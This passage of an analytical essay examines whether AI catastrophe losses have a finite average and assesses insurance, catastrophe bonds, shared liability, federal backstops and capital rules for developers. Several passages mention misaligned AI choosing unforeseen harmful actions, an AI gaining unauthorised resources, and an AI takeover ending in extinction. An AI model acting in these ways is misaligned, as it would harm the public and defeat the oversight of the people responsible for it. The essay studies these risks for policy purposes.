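Raising the capital requirement helps only if the maximum loss is fairly small. To bear half of the expected loss, the firm would need capital equal to about 8.6% of the maximum loss. If the maximum is $1 trillion, the firm would need $86 billion, which a few of the world's largest companies could afford, but if it is $100 trillion, the firm would need $8.6 trillion, which no company could hold.

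### Guarantee funds

One way to cover the remainder is to make other firms in the industry pay. In the United States, state guaranty funds pay policyholders when an insurer becomes insolvent, then charge the surviving insurers. Friedman, who proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, points out that the failed insurer has to use up its own money first, as with a deductible, so it still has a reason to be careful. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, charges riskier banks more.

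How much such a fund can help depends on the largest possible loss. Suppose 20 firms with $40 billion each agree to cover one another's excess losses. If only one firm suffers a serious loss, their combined $800 billion can cover about 99% of that firm's expected loss when the maximum is $1 trillion, but only 17% when it is $100 trillion.

The agreement also exposes every firm to the others' disasters. On its own, each firm has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year. If the losses are independent and have no maximum, the chance that at least one of them exceeds $800 billion is 2.2%, and a loss of that size would bankrupt all 20 firms. Actual guaranty funds avoid this pooling penalty by limiting what they can charge surviving insurers each year. They also cap most payments to policyholders, who bear the rest of the loss.

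### Nuclear pools and state backstops

Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must carry liability insurance, now $500 million, which it buys from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, even if the responsible operator is still solvent. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for further losses.

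Estimates of the tail index for nuclear accidents range from 0.6 to 0.7, which suggests that this second layer would usually be enough but would sometimes fall far short. With an index of 0.65, an accident that costs more than the $500 million of insurance has about a 1 in 10 chance of costing more than the full $16 billion. Doubling the total to $32 billion would lower that chance only to about 1 in 15.

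A firm with unlimited legal liability may still be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for the site. Compensation for the 2011 accident has passed ¥10 trillion. The government had to set up a public body to provide the money, which the company and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying over many years.

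Governments can also agree in advance to share extreme losses, as the United States did for terrorism after the attacks of 2001. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, each insurer first pays a deductible, and the federal government then covers 80% of its remaining insured losses from a large enough attack. The programme is capped at $100 billion of insured losses a year. Above that, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything, so policyholders bear the rest.

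## Do losses from AI have a finite average?

Whether AI losses have a finite average is an open question, because nobody has a record of them that could support an estimate of the tail index. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on analogy, theory and judgement. Insurers of nuclear plants and terrorism have at least some past disasters to learn from.

### What the loss records contain

According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, the insurer can clearly attribute only a limited number of losses to AI. It suspects that AI played a part in many more cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures, but often cannot prove it.

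Incident databases count events rather than financial losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the public AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases of harm or near-harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify those reports, including by severity, and warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used MIT's data to measure how concentrated the harm is, and found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. But a severity rating has a top category, so its average is finite however bad the worst incident was.

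Court cases and frauds do have dollar amounts. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and a verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which prices insurance for AI agents, bases its upper tail on the more than $460 million that Knight Capital lost through faulty automated trading.

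The Hill estimator gives a tail index of 0.48 for the first three of these losses. Replacing Arup with Knight Capital raises it to 1.2, which would make the average finite. Neither estimate is meaningful, because the sample is a handful of newsworthy cases with unrelated causes, and the largest loss is a negotiated payment over training data rather than damage done by a model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to the probability that a language model will answer a query harmfully. It estimates this probability for each test query, then forecasts the highest probability among the many queries that users will send. These probabilities cannot exceed one, and they don't measure how much damage a harmful answer would do.

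Trends in the number of incidents don't show how fat the tail is either. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They caution that the data are noisy, and they also see signs of "thickening tails", because cases have gone from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to false search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But if the number of incidents doubles every year, the largest loss should grow even if the tail never changes. It should grow by about 41% a year if α is 2 and fourfold a year if α is 0.5.

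### Arguments for a very fat tail

AI can cause harm through cyberattacks and pandemics, and some estimates for both imply an infinite average loss. If even a small share of AI incidents has an infinite average loss, the average over all AI incidents is also infinite. Suppose that losses from 999 in 1,000 AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of $1 million, and that losses from the remaining one follow the running example. The 999 incidents cost $2 million each on average, but the average over all 1,000 is infinite.

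An analyst would probably not notice the rare type, because it accounts for most of the losses only above about $100 million, and a record of 1,000 incidents has an 82% chance of containing no loss that large. In this sense, existing data describe only the body of the distribution.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* recommends a mixture of this kind. The analyst takes the body of the distribution from a similar non-AI system and adds a small probability ε of a loss from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose both ε and the shape parameter ξ. If they choose a ξ of one or more, the average is infinite however small ε is, so whether the average is finite is an assumption the experts make, not a result of the method.

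Another common argument is that many firms depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a shared model fails, every insured firm that uses it can have a claim at once, and describes the maximum loss as unbounded because the number of users keeps growing.

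An attack on a single supplier can greatly increase cyber insurance losses. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026) reports that vendor-related losses fell from 81.5% of one set of incurred losses in the first half of 2024 to 2.3% in the first half of 2026. The report it covers attributes the drop to the absence of another event as widespread as the attack on Change Healthcare.

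Sharing an AI model among many firms makes catastrophes larger, but it cannot make a finite average loss infinite. As *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes, the expected total is the sum of the individual expected losses, whether or not they are independent. If each of 100,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the expected total is $1 billion a year. If all the firms fail together, one year in 100 costs $100 billion, but the average is still $1 billion a year. The average would be infinite only if the loss per firm or the number of firms affected had a fat enough tail, and the number of firms using a model is limited.

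The argument from changing capabilities is closer to Weitzman's. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so old loss data soon lose their value. If an observation loses half its weight every four months and one observation arrives each month, the total weight never exceeds 6.3, however long the record. That is fewer than the 19 or so observations needed in the earlier Student-t example.

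That comparison depends on which incidents count. Four relevant incidents a month would meet the rule, and the databases record far more. But if only severe losses carry information about the tail, and one occurs each year, the effective sample size stays at about 1.1. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) likewise finds too few AI catastrophes to measure how strongly extreme losses occur together, and concludes that the estimate must rely on data from cloud outages and similar events.

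### Perrier's threshold model

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a fat tail from the way AI systems might fail. In the model, a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of an attack on a system's safeguards, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no damage until the parameter crosses a threshold, at which point the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. Perrier argues that the resulting damage has a Pareto-like tail.

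The proof uses two incompatible assumptions about damage at a small distance d past the threshold. In one part, damage behaves like d^(−q) for some positive q, so it grows without limit as d approaches zero. In another, damage starts at zero and grows like d^q. The table shows the tail in each case.

| Damage past the threshold | Control parameter | Tail index of damage | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
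| d^(−q) | any, if values near the threshold are possible | 1/q | infinite if q is at least 1 |
| d^q | normal or exponential tail | none (thinner than any power law) | finite |
| d^q | Pareto tail with index k | k/q | infinite if k is at most q |

The first row produces a fat tail without assuming one. Damage exceeds y only if d is below y^(−1/q), and the probability that d is that small shrinks as a power of y. But this only works if a system that barely crosses the threshold does far more damage than one that goes well past it, and Perrier gives no reason to expect that.

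Damage that grows with distance is more plausible, but then the result depends on the distribution of the control parameter. The average damage is finite if the parameter has a thin tail, but using a power-law tail means assuming the fat tail that the model was meant to explain. Computing power also has physical and financial limits.

Perrier's example does not behave as the model requires. In it, a system with control parameter c settles wherever x³ − cx has a local minimum. For negative c there is no minimum, so the system has no safe state. For positive c the minimum is at √(c/3), which is close to zero when c is just past the threshold of zero, so the system does not jump. Other formulas do produce sudden jumps, but a jump of limited size causes limited damage.

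Perrier also sets the shape parameter ξ to 1/q, but the first row of the table implies ξ = q. If damage is proportional to the size of the jump, q is ½ in the example. Perrier's formula then gives ξ = 2 and an infinite average, while the corrected one gives ξ = ½ and a finite average. The paper has no loss data and doesn't estimate the index, so it describes one way a fat tail could arise but provides no evidence that AI losses have one.

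### Arguments for a finite average

The world's wealth and population limit losses from AI, as they do for other hazards, and people's responses could make the tail thinner below those limits. Suppose each time a disaster has grown tenfold, people have the same chance of stopping it before it grows tenfold again. If that chance is 90%, losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so α is 1. Without the limits on wealth and population, the average would be finite only if people succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the running example, they succeed about 68% of the time.

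The chance of containing a disaster can change as it grows, because larger disasters attract more effort but can also overwhelm the people and systems responding to them. Trout and colleagues describe a response that would make matters worse. Insurers suddenly withdraw cover after a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, and the resulting slowdown costs several trillion dollars of output. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that any worst-case scenario should include humanity's likely best response. They also warn that misaligned AI systems might favour harmful actions that nobody has imagined, where a prepared response would help least.

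The case for borrowing an index from another hazard is also weak. An analyst who treats AI losses like nuclear accidents would use an index of about 0.65 and get an infinite average, while one who treats them like trading losses could use 3 and get a finite average. Past pandemics came from natural pathogens in a world with different medicine, so their index could be too high or too low for a pathogen designed with AI.

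A power law also assumes that small and large losses follow the same pattern. With α at 0.5, there is one loss above $1 trillion for every 32 above $1 billion, so counting the smaller losses helps to predict the larger ones. Human extinction caused by AI might not follow that pattern. An analyst could instead give it its own probability, separate from the power law. In a world of 8 billion people, a 3% chance of extinction adds 240 million expected deaths, which is a finite number that can be calculated without a tail index.

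### Extinction as a lump of probability

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use such a lump to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, it grows by 30% a year if the AI is aligned with human interests, but everyone dies immediately if it is not. The model assigns death a utility of zero.

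If W₀ is total discounted utility without the takeover and W₁ is the total with an aligned AI, society should accept an extinction probability p only if

(1 − p) × W₁ is at least W₀.

With a relative risk aversion (η) of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable p is 0.28%. (One passage misprints it as 0.0028%.) With the same values, society should accept certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results match because, at 3%, a loss 196 years away has a weight of about 0.28%.

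Several assumptions keep these answers finite. Discounting limits the value of an endless future. Setting utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption keeps death from being infinitely bad, as Weitzman's floor does. An η above 1 caps utility, so even explosive growth has limited value.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed minimum consumption. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which would fit a minimum of roughly one dollar per person per year. Utility today is then already 99.5% of its maximum, so faster growth can add almost nothing. If the minimum were 1% of today's consumption, as Weitzman derived, the acceptable risk would be about 6.2%, or 22 times as high.

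If η is below 1, the benefit becomes infinite rather than the loss. With η = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, the aligned future has infinite value, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the future without the takeover also has infinite value, so Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as "not defined".

They also calculate what society should pay to remove the risk. With η = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year. The answer is again finite, but the lump replaces the unknown tail index with an unknown probability, p. The estimates of p they quote run from below 0.01% to above 95%.

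### Building a distribution from scenarios

Expert surveys can supply such probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose mean probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from false or misleading information was 12.8% if current practices continued. But this gives only one point on the exceedance curve, and estimating a tail index requires at least two.

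Carpenter and colleagues propose getting more by adapting an exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, an agency would write a similarly specific scenario. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the subway shuts down.

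Underwriters who did not write the scenario would then estimate its yearly probability and its cost. The agency would combine their estimates with figures for past events, publish the result, and start again with a new scenario. Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate allows the underwriters to give a dramatic story a very low probability.

The procedure multiplies each scenario's yearly frequency by its average cost, then adds the results to get an expected yearly loss. For example, a scenario expected once in 500 years at a cost of $50 billion adds $100 million a year. An analyst with a 40% chance of thinking of that scenario would, on average, leave out $60 million a year.

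Carpenter and colleagues cannot show whether the average loss is infinite, because they assume that it is finite. They also assume that the losses have a moment-generating function, which rules out every power-law tail. Underwriters give each scenario a finite cost, so any list of scenarios has a finite total.

An analyst could still use the individual estimates to draw an exceedance curve. Suppose underwriters expect a $10 billion event once in 20 years, a $100 billion event once in 60 years and a $1 trillion event once in 200 years. The slope of the curve between the smallest and largest events gives a tail index of about 0.58, which implies an infinite average. If underwriters expect the $1 trillion event only once in 2,000 years, the index is about 1.06 and the fitted curve has a finite average.

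Underwriters are unlikely to be accurate enough for this. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers as a success. With very little data, the insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be within the right order of magnitude. An official estimate from the same period was one per 20,000 reactor-years. But in the example above, an error of one order of magnitude in a single frequency would change the answer.

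The index would also depend on which scenarios the agency wrote. Adding a second, equally likely $1 trillion scenario to the original three lowers it from 0.58 to 0.44. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that scenario writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble what they already know, and that they will fail to imagine some catastrophes. *R-BED* recommends using VaR or expected shortfall only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and otherwise reporting stress scenarios without inventing a figure for the tail.

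## What could capital-style rules for AI developers rest on?

Nobody yet knows whether AI losses have a finite average, so a rule that makes developers pay for them has to work either way. The main proposals depend on different numbers, some of which do not exist if the tail index is one or less.

| Proposal | Number it needs | Does it exist if the average loss is infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital set by expected shortfall | Average of the worst losses | Only with a declared maximum loss |
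| Capital set by VaR | One quantile | Yes, but it ignores anything larger |
| Mandatory insurance | Average payment up to the policy limit | Yes |
| Catastrophe bonds | Average payment up to the bond's value | Yes |
| Shared liability among developers | Each firm's share of the excess | Yes, but the firms may be unable to pay it |
| Federal backstop | Expected cost of the government's layer | Only if that layer has a limit |
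| Safety conditions | Scores and thresholds | Yes, because they don't use losses at all |

A quantity can have a value that no one knows. For example, a bond covering AI catastrophes always has some chance of paying out, but there is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate that chance.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Many private insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, mostly using standard templates that became available that January. Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's 2025 proposal bars claims involving "any actual or alleged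 use" of AI, so a company could lose cover because of an accusation alone.

Insurers don't always use the exclusions they obtain, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. But coverage already has wide gaps. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 90 as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available.

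CSIS blames three problems: the size of the maximum possible loss, the lack of a stable average loss, and insurers' inability to see how customers use AI. (Its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.) It illustrates the second problem with AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range makes premiums hard to set, but losses with a finite average can vary just as much.

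The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. That market has begun to form, but its coverage limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Abraham and Sharkey could be right about ordinary claims even if no insurer covers a catastrophe. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

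Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $50 million could recover at most $100,000. A capital requirement would not help that customer recover the rest, because the developer would not owe it.

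### Capital like a bank's

The most direct proposal would require developers to hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning that the models pursue goals the developers did not intend. One informal version sets the reserve as a share of the revenue from a model's output. The share would be 1% to 3% for a narrow system whose output can mostly be proved correct, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

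These percentages are illustrative and not derived from a loss distribution. To derive them as banking regulators do, a regulator would need a risk measure. For one loss a year from the running example, 99.5% VaR would give a requirement of $40 billion. 99% expected shortfall would give $91 billion if the declared maximum loss is $1 trillion, and $990 billion if it is $100 trillion, so whether any developer could meet a requirement based on expected shortfall depends on the maximum chosen.

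Basing the reserve on revenue avoids this problem, but revenue doesn't measure risk. A model that a company uses only for its own research earns no revenue, so the company would need no reserve for it, even if it were the company's most capable and least tested system.

### What could a developer pay?

Anthropic's recent share sale shows one developer's finances unusually clearly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the sale. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026) and raised $119.5 billion before expenses, including a private placement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). Adding this to the earlier holdings gives about $250 billion.

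This is twice the estimated $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. But Friedman also cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. The table compares that loss with the money that might be available to pay for it.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | 0.002% |
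| Proposed first AI catastrophe bonds | up to $500 million | 0.003% |
| Anthropic's cash after the share sale | about $250 billion | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's entire market value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | 9.4% |

The last row uses the valuation from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). It is far too optimistic, because a company's market value depends mainly on expected profits, which would probably collapse if its model caused a disaster on this scale.

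Much of the cash is also meant for other spending. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). After a catastrophe, victims might have to compete with suppliers for the remaining cash.

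In the running example, a loss has a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding $250 billion, and one in eight of those losses would exceed $16 trillion. If the largest possible loss were $100 trillion, a developer with $250 billion would bear just under 10% of the expected loss.

### Mandatory insurance

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plants must. He argues that insurers would examine developers closely before covering them and that developers would then invest more in safety.

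Insurance can make a company more or less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from the level of care a company takes without insurance. That level may be too low, for example because the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Buying insurance lowers it further, because the insurer now pays (moral hazard). The insurer can raise it again by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour, refusing cover or funding safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

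Trout finds the most potential in catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. If a product harms its buyers, the company loses sales, so it already has a reason to be careful. The threat of lost sales protects outsiders much less. AI developers also race for market share, may neglect safety research because competitors can copy the results, and often have overconfident founders.

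Trout mainly recommends a mandate that covers catastrophes rather than routine claims and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its owner. A captive can set money aside, but it brings in no outside money or independent inspector. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.

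The policy limit affects the insurer's behaviour as well as its costs. In the running example, a policy that pays up to $50 million costs the insurer $13 million on average, so a safeguard that halves the chance of any loss is worth about $6.6 million to the insurer. With a $20 billion limit, the same safeguard is worth about $141 million. But a safeguard that stops only losses above the limit is worth nothing to the insurer, even though those losses may be the reason for the mandate.

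Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout's proposed single insurer would not face the same price competition, but nobody has yet shown that it could judge the safety of frontier models.

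### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers buy protection from investors instead. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. They would get their money back unless a defined AI catastrophe occurred, in which case it would go towards the damage.

The proposal assumes that investors lose 2% of their money a year on average, and sets the developer's payment at

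2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the amount covered.

Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. No loss data support the assumed 2%, but the developers' payments would let investors break even on average losses of 10% to 14% a year, ignoring other costs.

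In the running example, a $500 million bond that covers losses between about $2.26 billion and $2.76 billion has an expected cost of exactly 2% a year. But any loss that reaches $2.26 billion has an even chance of exceeding $9 billion, and the bond would cover less than 6% of a $9 billion loss.

The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the price. Paying only after a court awards damages would tie payment to actual liability but could take years. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining unauthorised resources above some threshold, would be quick, but the event may be a poor measure of damage. Paying based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes about which developer was responsible, but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

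To restore that incentive, AI Frontiers proposes adjusting each developer's payment using an independent safety index, and argues that this would also make extinction less likely. Safer practices could well reduce both kinds of risk. But bond investors, like insurers, have no financial reason to care about safeguards that protect only against losses beyond what they cover.

The proposal also suggests that if nobody buys the bonds at plausible prices, AI may be riskier than developers assume. That inference is weak, since investors might also stay away because the triggers are unfamiliar, or because the bonds would probably lose value just as their technology shares were falling.

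### Sharing the excess

Friedman's shared residual liability would make the rest of the industry pay when a developer cannot cover the damage it causes. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The bill would be divided after the event, so nobody would have to calculate an average loss beforehand.

Friedman expects the rule to make developers watch one another. They might share safety tools, agree on audits or form a mutual insurer. The rule could require the responsible firm to use up its own money first, as with state guaranty funds. But Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt important safety work or let less careful buyers acquire its technology. The rule could instead set a fixed damage threshold or treat the other firms' contributions as loans that the responsible firm must repay.

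The rule would do more for incentives than for compensation. If five developers each had $250 billion, their combined $1.25 trillion would cover about 8% of a $16 trillion loss. They would probably have less, since a disaster caused by one company's AI could reduce the value of all five. As with the insurance pools discussed earlier, one firm's fat-tailed loss could also bankrupt the others. The rule also has no effect unless courts find a developer liable.

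CSIS proposes adding the federal government as a last layer of cover, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. It cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Public money would be used only after both ran out, so developers and insurers would still lose heavily from a disaster.

The government's expected cost depends on the upper limit of its coverage. Suppose private money covers the first $20 billion of a loss in the running example, and public money covers the rest up to $100 billion. The government's expected cost is then about $350 million a year. It rises to $1.7 billion if the limit is $1 trillion, and to $7.7 billion if the limit is $16 trillion. With no limit, the expected cost is infinite.

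CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages, because the loss data needed to calibrate it responsibly don't yet exist. The law would have to specify what type of AI failure and what size of loss qualify, and which official decides whether an event does. Clear terms would help avoid disputes like the one between the pharmaceutical company Merck and its insurers, who disagreed over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack. They settled only in 2024.

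A promise to cover a trillion-dollar loss has a cost even in years when nothing happens, just as an insurance policy does. CSIS claims that the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists about private insurance are right, because it would never pay out. But a healthy market for ordinary AI claims would not prevent a trillion-dollar loss.

### Rules that need no average

A rule can also limit what developers do, without putting a price on the damage. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) adapts ideas from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The paper covers AI systems that developers use internally, often before releasing them.

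The proposal has two layers. In the first, developers, outside researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a central coordinator, which passes each report to a specialist group with a response already planned. In the second, three scores determine how strict a developer's safeguards must be. Stricter safeguards could mean isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or ordering an independent audit. Mehta's "buffers" are therefore mainly controls on behaviour rather than a reserve of money.

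One score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10, and doubling its reach would double the score. Despite its name, the score is not a quantile like Value at Risk, and it doesn't use probabilities or dollar losses.

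Another score counts hours of expert testing, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have limited access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count as 1,000 if the testers can see inside the model, but as 200 if they can only send it queries. The last score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Safeguards become stricter if a model could do more harm, has been tested less or behaves less consistently.

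These scores remain finite whatever the tail index is, but nobody knows how they relate to the chance of a disaster. Banking regulators can at least say that a capital level is meant to allow one failure in 1,000 years, even if their models are wrong. The scores are also relative, so if every developer's systems become twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores don't change. Mehta partly addresses this problem by allowing the rules to be tightened immediately after dangerous test results.

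Developers could also manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their own risk models. To limit this, the Basel rules set a floor, so a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same purpose.

Thresholds of this kind already exist. Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger additional safety rules. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and Mehta notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

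Laws are harder for a developer to change. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state license up to five independent organisations to check AI systems against safety goals, starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but verification carries some weight as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified developer is not liable for harms in the category that the organisation checked. That would reward good practice but could leave victims with less compensation if the verification missed something.

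Stress scenarios don't need an average either. A regulator could ask each developer who would pay, and how, if its model caused $125 billion of damage, or $16 trillion. Anthropic could plausibly cover the smaller loss from its own funds, but no developer could cover the larger one, so each would have to explain how it would prevent such a loss.

### Is a capital requirement still worth having?

A capital rule could still help with ordinary losses, such as copyright claims, frauds and accidents, which are far smaller than a large developer's resources. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money because they cannot buy enough insurance. A required reserve would make that money more reliable. To set the reserve, someone outside the company would also have to examine its models.

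A reserve requirement could also slow reckless growth if riskier models needed larger reserves. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If all of that revenue counted toward the requirement, a reserve of 20% to 35% would be about $14 billion to $24 billion. That is up to a third of the company's spending commitments for the next 12 months, which is enough to influence its plans, but less than 0.2% of a $16 trillion loss.

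However, a precise-looking requirement could create false confidence. As with banks' operational losses, the amount would depend heavily on the tail index, which no record of AI losses can yet establish. Mehta acknowledges a similar danger for his own scores, which might resemble banking rules but lack the conditions that make those rules work, such as audited accounts and central banks that can lend in a crisis.

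Capital rules could also entrench the largest companies. Anthropic could set aside $14 billion from its cash, but a start-up could not. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but a small company's model might still help someone start a pandemic, and the company would have even less money to compensate the victims. Mehta would base requirements on a model's capability and reach. That is better than basing them on the developer's revenue, but a start-up with a capable model could still face costs it cannot afford.

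The most basic objection to capital rules is that a reserve cannot compensate people who have died, although it can pay to repair a damaged power grid. If the event also destroyed much of the economy, the reserve's assets might lose their value just when victims needed them. A capital rule can help with losses of that kind only by changing what developers do beforehand, and limits on dangerous activity can do that without an estimate of the average loss.
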